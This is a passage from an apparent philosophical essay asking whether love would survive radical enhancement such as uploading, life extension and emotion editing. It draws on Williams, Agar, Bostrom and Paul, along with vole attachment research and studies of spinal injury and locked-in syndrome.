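Love also exposes people to the misfortunes of those they love. In another of Fischer's examples, a woman dies while trekking in the Himalayas, and her parent, at home in the United States, dies of a heart attack five minutes later without having heard. Fischer thinks the parent was harmed in those five minutes, and he uses the case to show that an event can be bad for someone who could not have felt its effects. A mother who never aged would still be vulnerable in this way as long as anything could hurt her son.

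Nussbaum's argument is strongest against a being that nothing could harm and that loved only others whom nothing could harm. This is because she holds that emotions are judgements that something important is outside one's control. A being that controlled everything important to it could then feel fear, grief or compassion only by mistake. Her theory therefore ties love to vulnerability, though not to a body. The Stoics thought that having such control was the ideal. In *Compassion*, Nussbaum traces their view back to Socrates, who thought that nothing could harm a good person, and describes how they came to reject compassion as resting on false beliefs about the value of external things.

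Few transformations would go that far. An upload with secure backups might have almost no fear of death, but she could still be lonely or humiliated, and the people she loved could stop loving her. She could remove that last risk only by controlling what they felt, and most people would not call the result mutual love. Life extension would leave nearly every risk except ageing, and most drugs and gene edits would remove none. But a designer might build a successor to humans whose well-being did not depend on what happened to anyone else.

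Nussbaum gives good reason to expect that love would differ where needs do shrink. A mother whose son could not die of a fever would have a less urgent task, and her love would have less instrumental value to him. It would not follow that her love had less final value. Nor would it follow that her love would become playful because it was optional, since she was already free not to adopt him. It is harder to say whether she would have become so attached to a baby who needed nothing from her, and Fischer's list of remaining dangers helps here only if some of them are serious.

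### Williams and the Makropulos case

Even if people with no natural limit to their lives loved deeply at first, they might not continue to. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would become intolerable. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. Her father, a sixteenth-century court physician, tested an elixir of life on her. By Williams's count she is 342, and everything bores her. She says that singing and silence are the same in the end, refuses another dose, and dies.

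Williams explained her state by distinguishing two kinds of desire. Some desires are conditional on staying alive. For example, a hospital patient may want pain relief for as long as she lives but hope not to live long. Categorical desires, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up, give a person a reason to go on living. Williams thought that a person's character limits the projects she can care about, so in time she would have done everything that made sense to her. If her character changed enough for new projects to interest her, it would be unclear why she should regard that distant person's life as a continuation of her own.

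Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, describes the state that Williams feared as indifference to the world and to oneself. This threatens love more than boredom does, since a bored man may still care about his wife. According to an essay published by the IEET, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has pointed out that the argument applies just as much to a very long life as to an eternal one. If Williams is right, people who live for several centuries would already be in danger.

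In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), Fischer replied by distinguishing self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. A man who climbs a mountain to prove that he has overcome his fear of heights has no reason to prove it again. But people can enjoy repeatable pleasures, such as good food, music and sex, again and again if they space them out and mix them. The philosopher Corliss Lamont remarked that he had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it.

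This answers the claim that an endless life must be joyless, but it does little to show that love would last, because someone could enjoy water and music forever and care about nobody. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, also consider desires focused on other people or on the world. They doubt that humanity will ever run out of diseases to cure or novels to write. Shelly Kagan imagined a mathematician who, after a million years, meets a problem she has never seen and thinks "so what?". Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that philosophers who argue this way picture life as a library with a fixed number of books. But people keep writing new books, and an old one can mean more to a reader who has lived longer. They add that it would be bizarre for someone to say they had had many friends and had already got everything they could from friendship.

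Love for a particular person seems especially hard to exhaust. The adoptive mother wants her son to be well, and his good health yesterday does not satisfy that wish today. He also changes, which gives her new things to learn about him. But Kagan's mathematician has stopped responding to new problems even though she has not run out of them. The same thing happens in some marriages after twenty years, though both partners still have plenty to say. Fischer's reply shows that love need not fade, but not how often it would.

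Elina Makropulos herself is weak evidence. She is a character in a play, and the people around her aged and died while she did not. Several lifetimes of bereavement might make anyone cold, and such repeated loss would be much less common in a society where everybody lived as long as she did.

Gorman concludes that even the best version of Williams's argument supports only the weaker claim that, although some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy immortality, nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Life Is Good* sets Williams against Thomas Nagel, who thought that if he could either live another week or die painlessly in a few minutes, he would always choose the week. Nagel inferred that he would be glad to live forever. That inference is too quick, since he could only report how the choice looked to him early on, and Makropulos lived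 through nearly 18,000 weeks before she gave up. Someone who remained free to stop would not have to bet on enjoying immortality, so a long life would be much less of a gamble for them, though a husband who stopped after 600 years would still leave someone behind.

Forgetting might also help. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) mentions the suggestion that people could "recycle" their desires once they no longer remembered having satisfied them. A couple might then fall in love again every few centuries, but they would lose their memories of each other, which many couples would count as a large part of what they had.

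Williams's argument bears on anyone who lives for centuries, whether in a body or as an upload. It doesn't cover drugs and gene edits that don't lengthen life, and it may not apply to successors who never lose interest in things. At most it shows that love would fade in some long-lived people, not that love would be impossible for them.

### Agar on a shared scale

*Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), by the philosopher Nicholas Agar, is about human abilities rather than death or the body. Agar welcomes moderate improvements to these abilities but opposes radical enhancement, which would raise important ones far beyond the present human range. He denies that an ability always becomes more valuable as it increases. A faster runner is always better for delivering a message. But people also value running a marathon as a human achievement, and an amateur can imagine what the champion's effort is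 like because it resembles her own. She could not do that with a being that ran the distance in a few minutes.

Relationships may depend on a shared scale in the same way. Friends and couples find the same things difficult and laugh at the same jokes. A radically enhanced woman might find her husband's conversation painfully slow and think the work she used to be proud of was trivial. She might not mind, because the enhancement would also have altered the standards she judged it by. Agar compares this with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which duplicates replace people in a town and recommend the change to everyone else. The duplicates' contentment gives the remaining humans no reason to join them.

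The gap could be enormous. If the adoptive mother became an upload and ran a thousand times faster than her son's brain, a half-hour bedtime story would feel to her like about three weeks. She could slow herself down for it, much as adults get down on the floor to play with toddlers. People already love newborn babies, dogs and parents with advanced dementia, so love doesn't require equal abilities. Friendship and marriage probably do require more nearly equal abilities, so Agar's worry is reasonable in those cases.

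If a couple or a whole community changed together, they would keep a common scale. They would lose their ties to the people who stayed behind and perhaps to their own past. Agar's argument therefore gives little reason to doubt that enhanced people could love each other. It does give people who value their present relationships a reason not to change alone, and it supports the claim that those relationships would matter less to them afterwards.

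Growing up is an awkward case for Agar. A six-year-old girl might be sad to learn that she will stop caring about her dolls and lose touch with her best friend, but few people think this gives her a reason to remain a child. Agar can answer that she is growing into a kind of life that other humans already lead and can vouch for. Nobody can yet vouch for a radically enhanced life, though Bostrom thinks some such lives would be very good.

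Neither longer life nor uploading raises Agar's problem by itself. A 300-year-old with an ordinary mind is still on the human scale, and so is a faithful upload that runs at ordinary speed. Gene editing raises the problem only if it increases abilities very greatly. Successors designed differently from humans would have no earlier friendships to lose, but humans might be unable to make friends with them.

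Roden (2013) argues in *The Disconnection Thesis* that if posthumans differed from us as much as we differ from other primates, we might be unable to evaluate their lives fairly. He imagines minds that think together in a shared workspace without language, and so might lose the kinds of belief and desire that sentences express. A mother's wish for her son to be well is a desire of that kind, so minds that lost it could not love quite as she does. They might still form attachments, as babies do before they can speak.

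If Roden is right, nobody can now say whether such a life would be better or worse than ours. Agar can accept this, because he needs only the narrower claim that people would lose particular things they value now. Roden also argues that humans could evaluate posthuman life only by seeing it emerge, and so have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them. But if posthumans were so different, people who stayed human might watch them closely and still be unable to tell whether they loved one another.

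## The view that redesigned people would keep love and deepen it

Bostrom fears that competition could eliminate love, but he also hopes that people could redesign themselves to love more deeply than anyone does now. He can consistently hold both views because the fear is about uncontrolled selection between different kinds of minds, while the hope is about what people could do with the power to change themselves. The hope assumes that people who could edit their emotions would choose to keep love, and he does much less to defend that assumption.

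### Emotion as a capacity

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom asks readers to imagine changing gradually. At first your bad knee heals, your memory improves, you hear more in music, and "you feel a deeper warmth and affection for those you love". You still get angry when anger is justified. By your 170th birthday, you and your friends play a new kind of game that combines art, dance and humour, and it is more fun than anything you did in your first hundred years.

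Of the three capacities he would enhance, he finds it hardest to say what would count as an improvement in emotion. He starts from changes people already try to make. They meditate to become calmer, work to overcome irrational fears, try to feel less contempt, and train themselves to respond with more empathy to people they trust. An emotional enhancement would take such efforts further. He allows that many different kinds of character could be excellent.

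He also suspects that some valuable emotions are beyond what human brains can produce. Children find it hard to see why adults make so much fuss about romantic love, and adults may find the emotions of posthumans just as hard to understand. The comparison makes it plausible that such emotions exist, but it doesn't show that they would leave love intact. People who fall in love usually go on loving their parents, which is mildly encouraging.

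Bostrom's case relies partly on the people best placed to judge. Most healthy 90-year-olds would like another year of good health, and he has observed that gifted musicians seem at least as keen to improve as unmusical people. He offers no similar evidence about emotion. It isn't obvious that the most loving people wish they loved more, since some of them may already lose a lot of sleep over the people they love.

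He also argues from the number of lives that posthumans could lead. These lives are like the land outside a deep valley where a tribe has always lived. A sage who has climbed the ridge reports plains, forests and a sea. The tribe could reasonably guess that so much land contains great riches, but it could just as reasonably guess that it contains great dangers. Changing one's own desires may also be harder to reverse than a journey, because a traveller who dislikes the plains can walk home, but a person with new desires may no longer want to go back.

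### Lewis's dispositional theory

Bostrom (2005), in *Transhumanist Values*, argues that posthuman values may already be ours, in which case pursuing them would not mean giving up our own values for alien ones. He bases this argument on David Lewis's theory of value. Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a paper first published in 1989, defines values roughly as what we are disposed to value under ideal conditions. In Bostrom's version, something is one of your values exactly when you would want to want it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as you could.

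The phrase "want to want" excludes cravings that a person would rather not have. Requiring clear thinking excludes wishes that rest on confusion. Being acquainted with something means knowing what it is like, and a child is not yet acquainted with romantic love. The definition concerns what a person *would* want if she met these conditions, so she doesn't have to actually meet them. Romantic love may therefore already be a value for a ten-year-old who finds it ridiculous. Likewise, some posthuman emotion could be a value for you now, even though your brain cannot produce it, and in seeking it you would be following your present values.

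The theory also supports keeping love. The woman who adopted a boy knows well what it is like to love him, and she presumably wants to go on wanting his good. But the theory ties value to a person's dispositions, which editing changes, so it has the same problem as the appeal to values on reflection. Love could be a value for the mother before she took a drug that dulled attachment but not afterwards, and the theory doesn't determine whether her earlier or later dispositions should count.

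In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) discusses a similar problem involving different people, asking what dispositional theories of value should say if people's dispositions do not converge. Self-editing could produce the same disagreement within a single life. Perfect acquaintance makes the problem worse, because the mother might have to lose her attachment to know fully what it is like to live without any, and she would then no longer be the same judge.

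### Love in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligent AI safely and use it well. Human effort then serves no practical purpose, and human nature becomes "fully malleable". He asks what could still give life meaning. In a review, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that the book treats job loss as a fairly superficial problem, which a good culture of leisure could solve. The harder problem is that even self-improvement would become pointless, because tiny robots could exercise your body while you slept and brain editing could give you knowledge without study.

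Parents and friends would face this problem too. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom said that if AI systems became better company than people, we would lose one of the ways we are useful to those close to us. He compared practical needs to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts together, and wondered whether people without them would become contented "pleasure blobs".

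He answers by adding sources of value one at a time. He starts with pleasure, and thinks people who look down on it might change their minds if they could sample what advanced technology would offer. He then adds richer experiences, such as taking pleasure in beauty or in understanding a truth. Next he adds what he calls artificial purpose. For example, a golfer sets herself the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into eighteen holes, and the goal includes using only a club. Play would therefore survive easily, since games already consist of goals that nobody needs to reach. Curiosity would do less well, because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out, if AI systems had already made every worthwhile discovery, people could still contemplate the results, but nobody would want their help finding more.

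Love may be better protected than curiosity. According to The Independent, one of the book's "five rings of defence" against futility is "sociocultural entanglement", which includes caring for someone you love and making a gift by hand to express a feeling. A machine could bake the adopted boy a better birthday cake, but if he wants one made by his mother, he still needs her to make it.

The Astral Codex Ten reviewer describes a more contrived way of being needed, in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb makes a real difference to somebody. The reviewer finds this gimmicky. The boy's wish is different because it comes from loving his mother, not from a plan to keep her occupied. But if people could redesign their own nature, he could also edit the wish away, so this kind of entanglement protects love only as long as people choose to keep it. The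 reviewer asks how anyone could atone for sins after using technology to remove their sinfulness, and it is just as hard to see how a mother could be of use to a son who had removed his need for her.

Bostrom also considers whether love could itself make life meaningful. As Hammerton explains, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must produce something of value, which people in a solved world could hardly do. Bostrom asks why being a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things around her isn't enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither defends this theory systematically against its rivals nor explains how to weigh pleasure against lost meaning. The second omission is serious because, without a way to weigh them, nobody can say whether a blissful life would make up for the loss of love.

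### Love drugs

People can already make small changes to their emotions with drugs. In *Love Drugs* (2020), Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu discuss drugs that might strengthen attachment and drugs that might end it. One of their main examples is MDMA, also known as ecstasy, which some American therapists gave to couples before the government banned it in 1985. Earp and Savulescu want research into whether MDMA, alongside counselling, could help couples talk honestly and feel close again.

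Why has evolution not already made people's attachments as strong as they would like? Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, recommend asking this kind of question about any proposed enhancement and describe three kinds of good answer. The trait may have had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits for our ancestors but no longer do. Evolution may have favoured something other than what we value. Or we may have tools that evolution lacked.

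A drug that steadied love between partners could pass this test on the second ground. Earp and Savulescu argue that natural selection shaped human attachment to get children raised, not to keep couples happy for fifty years. People who want that lasting happiness have a reason to improve on the attachment they inherited. A drug that dulled a parent's fear for her child would need more care, because the fear may still be useful. *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), written in the voice of an imagined future self, gives a similar warning: "All emotions have a function." It advises people to weed out suffering slowly, in case they damage something they need.

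Some people love partners who beat them, and may want to stop. In a 2013 paper with Olga Wudarczyk and Anders Sandberg, Earp and Savulescu argued that a drug against love would be easiest to justify when the love is clearly harmful, the person wants to be rid of it, the drug helps her follow her considered goals over her immediate feelings, and she may be unable to overcome those feelings without it. Lewis's theory fits this case well. She wants her partner but does not want to want him, so removing the desire serves her values.

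Bostrom hopes people will use much more powerful techniques in this way, removing attachments that conflict with what they value and strengthening the ones they endorse. A family or a church could coerce someone into taking such a drug because it disapproved of whom they loved. But even if a person chose every change freely, the changes could add up to a result she would never have chosen.

### Drift by approved steps

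Suppose the adoptive mother has become an upload who can adjust her own emotions, and someone offers her an edit that would remove her attachment to her son and leave her perfectly content. She refuses because she judges the offer by what she cares about now, her son, and the contented woman who would replace her might not look after him. The same reasoning applies to any agent that foresees how a change would affect its aims, because it would usually do less to bring something about if it stopped wanting it. This is the best reason to expect that people who could edit love would keep it.

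Now suppose the edit removes only 1% of the strength of her attachment, and in return she worries a little less and sleeps better. Her son would not notice the difference, so she accepts. The next year she considers another 1% edit, compares the result with how she feels by then, and accepts again. After *n* edits, 0.99^*n* of the original strength remains, which is about half after 69 edits and about 5% after 300. At the start she would have been horrified by this outcome, even though she approved every edit that led to it.

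Scott Alexander used a similar example in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). No sum would persuade Gandhi to take a pill that made him a murderer. But he might accept a million dollars to take a pill that made him 1% less reluctant to kill, and then another million for the next pill. He might plan to stop at 95% of his original reluctance, but by then he would care slightly less about stopping, so foresight alone does not solve his problem. Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to set a limit before the first pill and arrange in advance a penalty for going further.

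Each edit may also be easier to accept than the last. In a simple model, how bad an edit seems to the mother is the amount of attachment it removes multiplied by how much she cares about losing each unit. Once her attachment has halved, a 1% edit removes half as much as the first one did. If she also cares half as much about each unit, the edit seems only a quarter as bad. It still gives her the same extra sleep, so she has less and less reason to refuse.

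Her love would fade this way only if the edits mostly weakened it. If each of 300 edits were equally likely to strengthen or weaken her attachment by 1%, there would be about a three in four chance that it ended up within 20% of its original strength. Many people wish they were more patient and affectionate, and some would use the technology to become so.

Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, gives reasons to expect such pressure. He begins with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA into a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat, so strands that dropped the unnecessary parts copied themselves faster. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220. Sotala argues that human nature also depends on constraints, such as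 having separate minds and desires we cannot rewrite, and that technology will loosen them one after another.

Much of Sotala's argument concerns selection between agents rather than drift within one person. The RNA had no desires, and fast strands displaced slow ones. But he also describes a temptation that doesn't require competition. Someone having a bad day adjusts her brain to feel a little better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less repellent, so she adjusts her brain a little more, and she envies people who are never unhappy. She keeps going because the relief is immediate and each loss is too small to notice.

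This seems a realistic account of how people might unintentionally lose love. Love brings worry, jealousy and grief, and someone who wanted relief from these might find that the simplest edit weakened the attachment behind them. The outcome depends partly on how precise the technology is. If the mother could reduce her fear and keep her concern for her son, she would have much less reason to weaken her attachment to him. Sotala is more pessimistic and expects every attempt to control the process to fail and humanity eventually to vanish. His argument supports the claim that drift is a real danger, but it doesn't justify that much confidence.

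### Safety pacts

The mother could prevent the drift by comparing every proposed version of herself with the original instead of the latest one. Suppose she decides at the start that her attachment must never fall below 90% of its original strength. Ten edits would leave it at 90.4% and an eleventh at 89.5%, so she would stop after ten, having gained some of the extra sleep.

In a footnote to *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom suggests enforcing such a rule with what he calls a safety pact. Before changing yourself, you give people you trust the power to reverse the change if they believe it has altered you in a way you would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could have an unedited copy of herself supervise, with authority to undo the edits within a set period. That copy would serve as the fixed standard that the mother's 90% rule requires, though Bostrom names no percentage.

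If the mother made a new pact before every edit, each new copy would compare her only with last year's version, and none would ever object. So the first copy has to keep its authority throughout and stay unchanged, perhaps by remaining switched off between inspections, since an overseer who lived through the same three centuries could drift too. If edits could be reversed only within a year, the copy would have to object while the total loss was still small.

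Safety pacts would also be hard on the edited person. She may be happy as she is and object strongly when her old self proposes to change her back. She agreed to the arrangement, much as Odysseus told his sailors to keep him tied to the mast, but her decision might bind her for centuries rather than an afternoon. A fixed standard would also preserve mistakes. If a woman set it while in love with a violent man, it would protect that attachment.

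One person's pact also would not bind her descendants. If each generation let its attachment fall to 90% of its parents' level and treated that as the new standard, about 5% of the original attachment would remain after 28 generations. A society would therefore need some standard that outlasted individuals, but an unwise standard would be hard to correct.

The overseers of a pact could also measure the wrong thing. In Bostrom's own story, the enhanced person stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends and finds new ones who share his wider interests. His capacity for affection has grown, so an overseer who measured its strength would not object, even though his old friends have lost him. The adoptive mother could likewise keep all her warmth but gradually direct it towards people she found more interesting than her son.

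Bostrom lists conditions that would help a person remain herself through great changes. She would add capacities without losing old ones, change gradually, choose each step freely, keep exercising her old abilities, and retain her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships. The changes would also fit the story of her life. Changing gradually and choosing each step freely don't protect the mother in the drift example. The requirement to keep old capacities protects her much better, provided that she measures the loss from the beginning. She could meet the condition about desires and still lose love, because it requires her to retain only many of her desires.

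Bostrom observes that some interests depend on how a person happens to be. People have an interest in sleep, for example, but this gives them no reason to avoid becoming beings that need no sleep. Other interests give a person reason to avoid any change that would remove them. His example is a husband, Mr. Bloggs, who is so committed to his wife that he should not become posthuman against her wishes. Most parents' love for their children seems to be of this kind. Bostrom thinks people could usually keep their commitments after enhancement, and could often fulfil them better.

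### Choices that nobody can judge beforehand

An overseer who knows what love is can judge whether it has weakened, but a new emotion is harder to judge. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices lead to experiences that people cannot imagine until they have them, and that also change what they care about. In one of her examples, you are offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they say that it is wonderful but that no human can understand what it is like. You can't work out how good that life would be for you, and it is unclear whether to judge it by your present preferences or by the ones you would have as a vampire.

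Paul thinks having a first child is a real case of this sort. The adoptive mother could not have known what it would be like to love this boy, or how much her other concerns would change. Paul suggests that someone facing such a choice can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become. Wanting to discover this may be a good reason to adopt a child or try a new emotion, but it is a poor reason for the mother to give up love. Her son would lose a mother who loved him, and she can know that without knowing how a life without attachment would feel.

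The testimony of people who have already made the change would not necessarily settle the matter. Bostrom relies on this kind of testimony when he discusses disability. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than become paraplegic, but most paraplegic people find their lives worth living, and he thinks they are the better judges. However, if experience always made people better judges, we would also have to trust those who had removed their capacity for love and were glad of it.

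People who become paraplegic usually still care about their families, friends and work, and find they can pursue most of what they cared about before, whereas someone who has edited love away may remember it accurately but no longer see why it mattered. Her report is good evidence of how contented she is, but weak evidence about whether the exchange was worth making. Agar's worry about enhanced people who recommend their own condition is therefore strongest when the change affects the standards they use to judge it.

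Andrés Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* raises a more general objection to Bostrom. Vaccari argues that to claim posthuman lives would be better than human ones, we must be able to imagine posthumans as beings like us, with values continuous with ours. We also need values that enough people share, or we could not say that the change would be good for people in general. A person can agree to try kite-surfing without knowing what it is like, because she knows it is safe and she likes flying and taking risks. If posthuman goods are beyond our understanding, we have no comparable reasons to pursue them. Vaccari concludes that an unknown good cannot be a reason for anything, and that the idea of posthumanity should carry no weight in debates about enhancement.

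The objection works well against the more extravagant promises. People have little reason to give up love for an emotion if all anyone can say about it is that it would be wonderful. The objection works less well against the early part of Bostrom's story. People know what affection is, and a mother who often snaps at her son when she is tired can understand why it would be good to be warmer and more patient.

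Vaccari's conclusion also seems too strong for the unknown emotions. People explore unfamiliar places partly because they do not know what is there, and this is reasonable when they risk little and can come back. Bostrom likewise recommends exploring posthuman life step by step, and says that people may not know which parts of themselves they would sacrifice until they understand the options better. This advice is sensible only if people remain able to refuse as they explore. The mother could try a new emotion for a month, with an unedited copy of her entitled to reverse the change, and keep her love for her son throughout. A month without that love would be much riskier, because at the end she might see no reason to go back.

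## What happens to love and values when bodies and brains change today

Neuroscientists have altered attachment in small rodents, and injuries, diseases and medicines change the bodies and brains of many people. These cases give some idea of what love depends on and how people judge such changes afterwards, although nobody can yet remove a parent's attachment for a month and then restore it.

### Attachment in voles

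Prairie voles are small North American rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their young together, which fewer than 5% of mammal species do. Meadow voles look much like them but live alone and mate with many partners. Prairie voles have far more receptors for vasopressin, a hormone closely related to oxytocin, in the ventral pallidum, a part of the brain's reward system.

Lim, Wang and colleagues, in *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species* (2004), gave male meadow voles the prairie vole's receptor pattern by using a modified virus to carry the prairie vole's receptor gene into the ventral pallidum. In 11 males, receptor density there rose to about three times the level in untreated animals. The 20 controls were 11 males that received an irrelevant gene and 9 in which the injection missed its target. Each male lived with a receptive female for 24 hours. The researchers then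 tethered her in one chamber of a cage and an unfamiliar female in another, and recorded how long the male huddled with each over three hours. All 11 treated males spent more time with their partner, compared with 12 of the 20 controls, which is about what chance would produce. The treated males spent no more time with strangers than the controls did, so the gene had not simply made them more sociable.

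The new receptors worked only because meadow voles already had most of what a partner preference requires. When the researchers gave the treated males a drug that blocks one kind of dopamine receptor, the preference disappeared. The researchers think the added receptors helped the brain's reward circuit associate the pleasure of mating with one female's smell. Some of the controls also preferred their partner, so ordinary meadow voles probably have the potential for attachment.

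The treatment had much less effect on paternal care. In a small test with six males per group, treated males approached pups sooner and stayed nearer to them, but did not lick, groom or retrieve them more. Attachment to a mate and care for the young seem to depend on partly separate circuits, even in a vole. Editing one kind of love might therefore leave another almost unchanged.

*Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a strong reason to doubt that love is a single component that engineers could insert or remove, even though the previous experiment might suggest that it is. Many researchers had thought the oxytocin receptor was essential because, in earlier experiments, oxytocin made prairie voles form bonds and drugs that block its receptor prevented them. Berendzen's team used gene editing to breed three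 lines of prairie voles without a working receptor, let each animal live with a mate for a week, and then offered it a choice between the mate and a stranger. Among the 106 voles tested that lacked the receptor, both males and females in all three lines preferred their mates, much as ordinary voles did.

These voles also spent as much time with their pups as ordinary parents. But fewer of their pups survived to weaning, and those that did weighed less, probably because the mothers' milk flowed less well. In mice, by contrast, the pups of mothers without the receptor die within a day of birth.

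Blocking the receptor with drugs prevented bonding but removing it did not, probably in part because the drugs acted on adult brains that had grown up with the receptor. The edited voles never had it, and their brains may have developed another way to form bonds. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin production, but they could not rule out subtler compensation. The drugs may also have affected other receptors, and oxytocin may be able to act through the vasopressin receptor.

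Vasopressin may be harder to replace. According to the review *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species*, male prairie voles lost their partner preference completely when researchers reduced the vasopressin receptor in the ventral pallidum. But *Individual Differences in Social Behavior and Cortical Vasopressin Receptor* notes that this mechanism, which explains the difference between vole species, does not seem to be general.

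Love therefore probably depends on more than one mechanism, which fits Hanson's expectation that loyalty is spread through a complex mind. A drug that interfered with bonding in adults might work even if the corresponding edit to an embryo did not, because the growing brain might compensate for the edit. Having several mechanisms may make love harder to remove, but a determined designer could still remove them in turn, and so could long selection.

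Research on voles also provides little evidence about concern for a loved one's wellbeing, which Frankfurt considered central to love. A male that huddles with one female for three hours clearly prefers her company, but nobody has shown that he cares how she fares when he is not there.

### Emotion after spinal injury

If James was right that an emotion is the feeling of changes in the body, people who lose most sensation from their bodies should lose much of their emotion. Hohmann (1966) tested this in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*. Hohmann, himself a paraplegic psychologist, interviewed 25 men at a veterans' hospital in California. Their injuries ranged from the neck to the base of the spine and were 2 to 17 years old. He asked each man to recall an emotional incident from before the injury and a comparable one from after it.

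Sexual excitement had weakened in 24 of the men, anger in 20 and fear in 18. The decline was generally greater in men with higher injuries, who had lost more feedback from their bodies. One man dropped a cigarette in bed where he could not reach it. He eventually put it out and was surprised that he had not felt afraid. Another still shouted at injustice because he had learned that people would otherwise take advantage of him, but he called what he felt "a mental kind of anger".

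Tender feelings, by contrast, grew stronger. Of the 25 men, 23 said they now wept or choked up more easily at farewells, in church or during a touching film, and none said they did so less easily. Several said that sex now meant something to them only with a woman they cared about. One man, who had been unfaithful to two previous wives, thought he might be in love for the first time. There are only a few such remarks, and some of the men had grown older, which may explain part of the change. But the remarks are some evidence against the idea that love is mostly the feeling of bodily arousal.

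Hohmann's method had serious weaknesses. The men were comparing their present feelings with memories up to 17 years old. Hohmann and the head of the hospital's spinal unit already expected to find a decline, and Hohmann conducted the interviews and scored the answers himself. But his own injury helped him get honest answers. Some of the men had told an earlier, able-bodied interviewer that little had changed, and they admitted to Hohmann that they had misled that interviewer because they didn't want to seem odd.

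Later studies did not confirm the general decline. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher found that people with spinal injuries still reported intense emotions, often at least as strong as before. They concluded that feeling bodily arousal may strengthen an emotion but is not necessary for it.

Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, repeated Hohmann's study with 37 patients and better safeguards. They trained assistants to do the interviews and told these assistants that the rival theories of emotion were equally valid. Patients recalled matching episodes from before and after the injury and marked which of a set of statements applied to each. Some statements described the body, such as shaky hands, and others thoughts and impulses, such as wanting comfort. Among the 23 patients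 who could recall two comparable frights, the average score for the mental side of fear rose from 10.8 to 13.1, while the score for the bodily side stayed at 7.6. Anger changed little.

The patients also rated how the strength, speed, duration and frequency of five emotions had changed. On 18 of the 20 scales, the average rating showed more emotion after the injury. Grief is the one of the five most closely tied to love, and of the 34 patients who rated its intensity, 15 said it had become stronger and none said it had become weaker. But a broken spine gives people a lot to grieve over, which might have hidden some loss in their capacity to feel.

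Researchers still disagree about how spinal injuries affect emotion. Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, discuss an experiment in which people with complete spinal injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty judging their own responses to frightening and angry scenes. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* cites research in which patients reported less intense emotion, especially after complete injuries high in the spine.

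Bodily feedback probably adds force to fear and anger, at least in some people, but there is little evidence that losing it would end affection. If the adoptive mother broke her neck, she might feel less of a jolt on hearing that her son had a fever, but she would presumably still send for a doctor, and for the same reason.

James could rightly answer that a spinal injury leaves much of the body's influence intact. The vagus nerve carries signals from the heart and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord, hormones still circulate in the blood, and the face still moves. A person with a spinal injury is therefore quite a poor model of an upload with no simulated body. The injury shows that emotion can survive a large loss of bodily feedback, but not whether it can survive a total loss.

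### Well-being in locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually after a stroke in the brainstem. Many can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association, asking them to rate their well-being from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before the illness. Of the 65 people whose answers the researchers could analyse, 47 rated it zero or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 gave negative ratings, with a median of −4.

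The surveyed locked-in patients' relationships seem to have suffered less than their other activities. While 82% were comfortable in their personal relationships, only 21% spent most of the day on things they considered important. This is some evidence that love can survive the loss of physical abilities. It is much weaker evidence that love can survive without bodily feeling, because locked-in patients mainly lose movement and often keep sensation, including pain. By the time of the survey, about half had also recovered some speech, and 70% had recovered some movement in their limbs.

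The figure of 72% happy may well be too high. Seventy-seven people never replied, and the researchers excluded another 26 because of missing answers. If all of them were unhappy, the share of happy members would be 28%. That extreme is unlikely, but the excluded patients did report more pain than the others. The happiness reports are also hard to interpret because only about half of the patients wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. But only 4 of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia said they wanted it.

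People who had been locked in for longer were more often happy. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy patients may have changed their needs and values to suit their condition, while the unhappy ones could not give up their old ones. They admit that the pattern might instead arise because unhappy patients died sooner. A follow-up makes adaptation more plausible. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, researchers surveyed 39 locked-in patients in 2007 and again in 2013, and nearly 75% reported a stable or better quality of life.

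If the patients did adapt by changing their values, their happiness is ambiguous evidence about radical transformation. It shows that outsiders can badly underestimate how good a life they have not lived is, and *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reports that relatives and caregivers often do so. But the patients' contentment is reassuring mainly because they kept their ties to others, as did the paraplegic people whose testimony Bostrom relies on.

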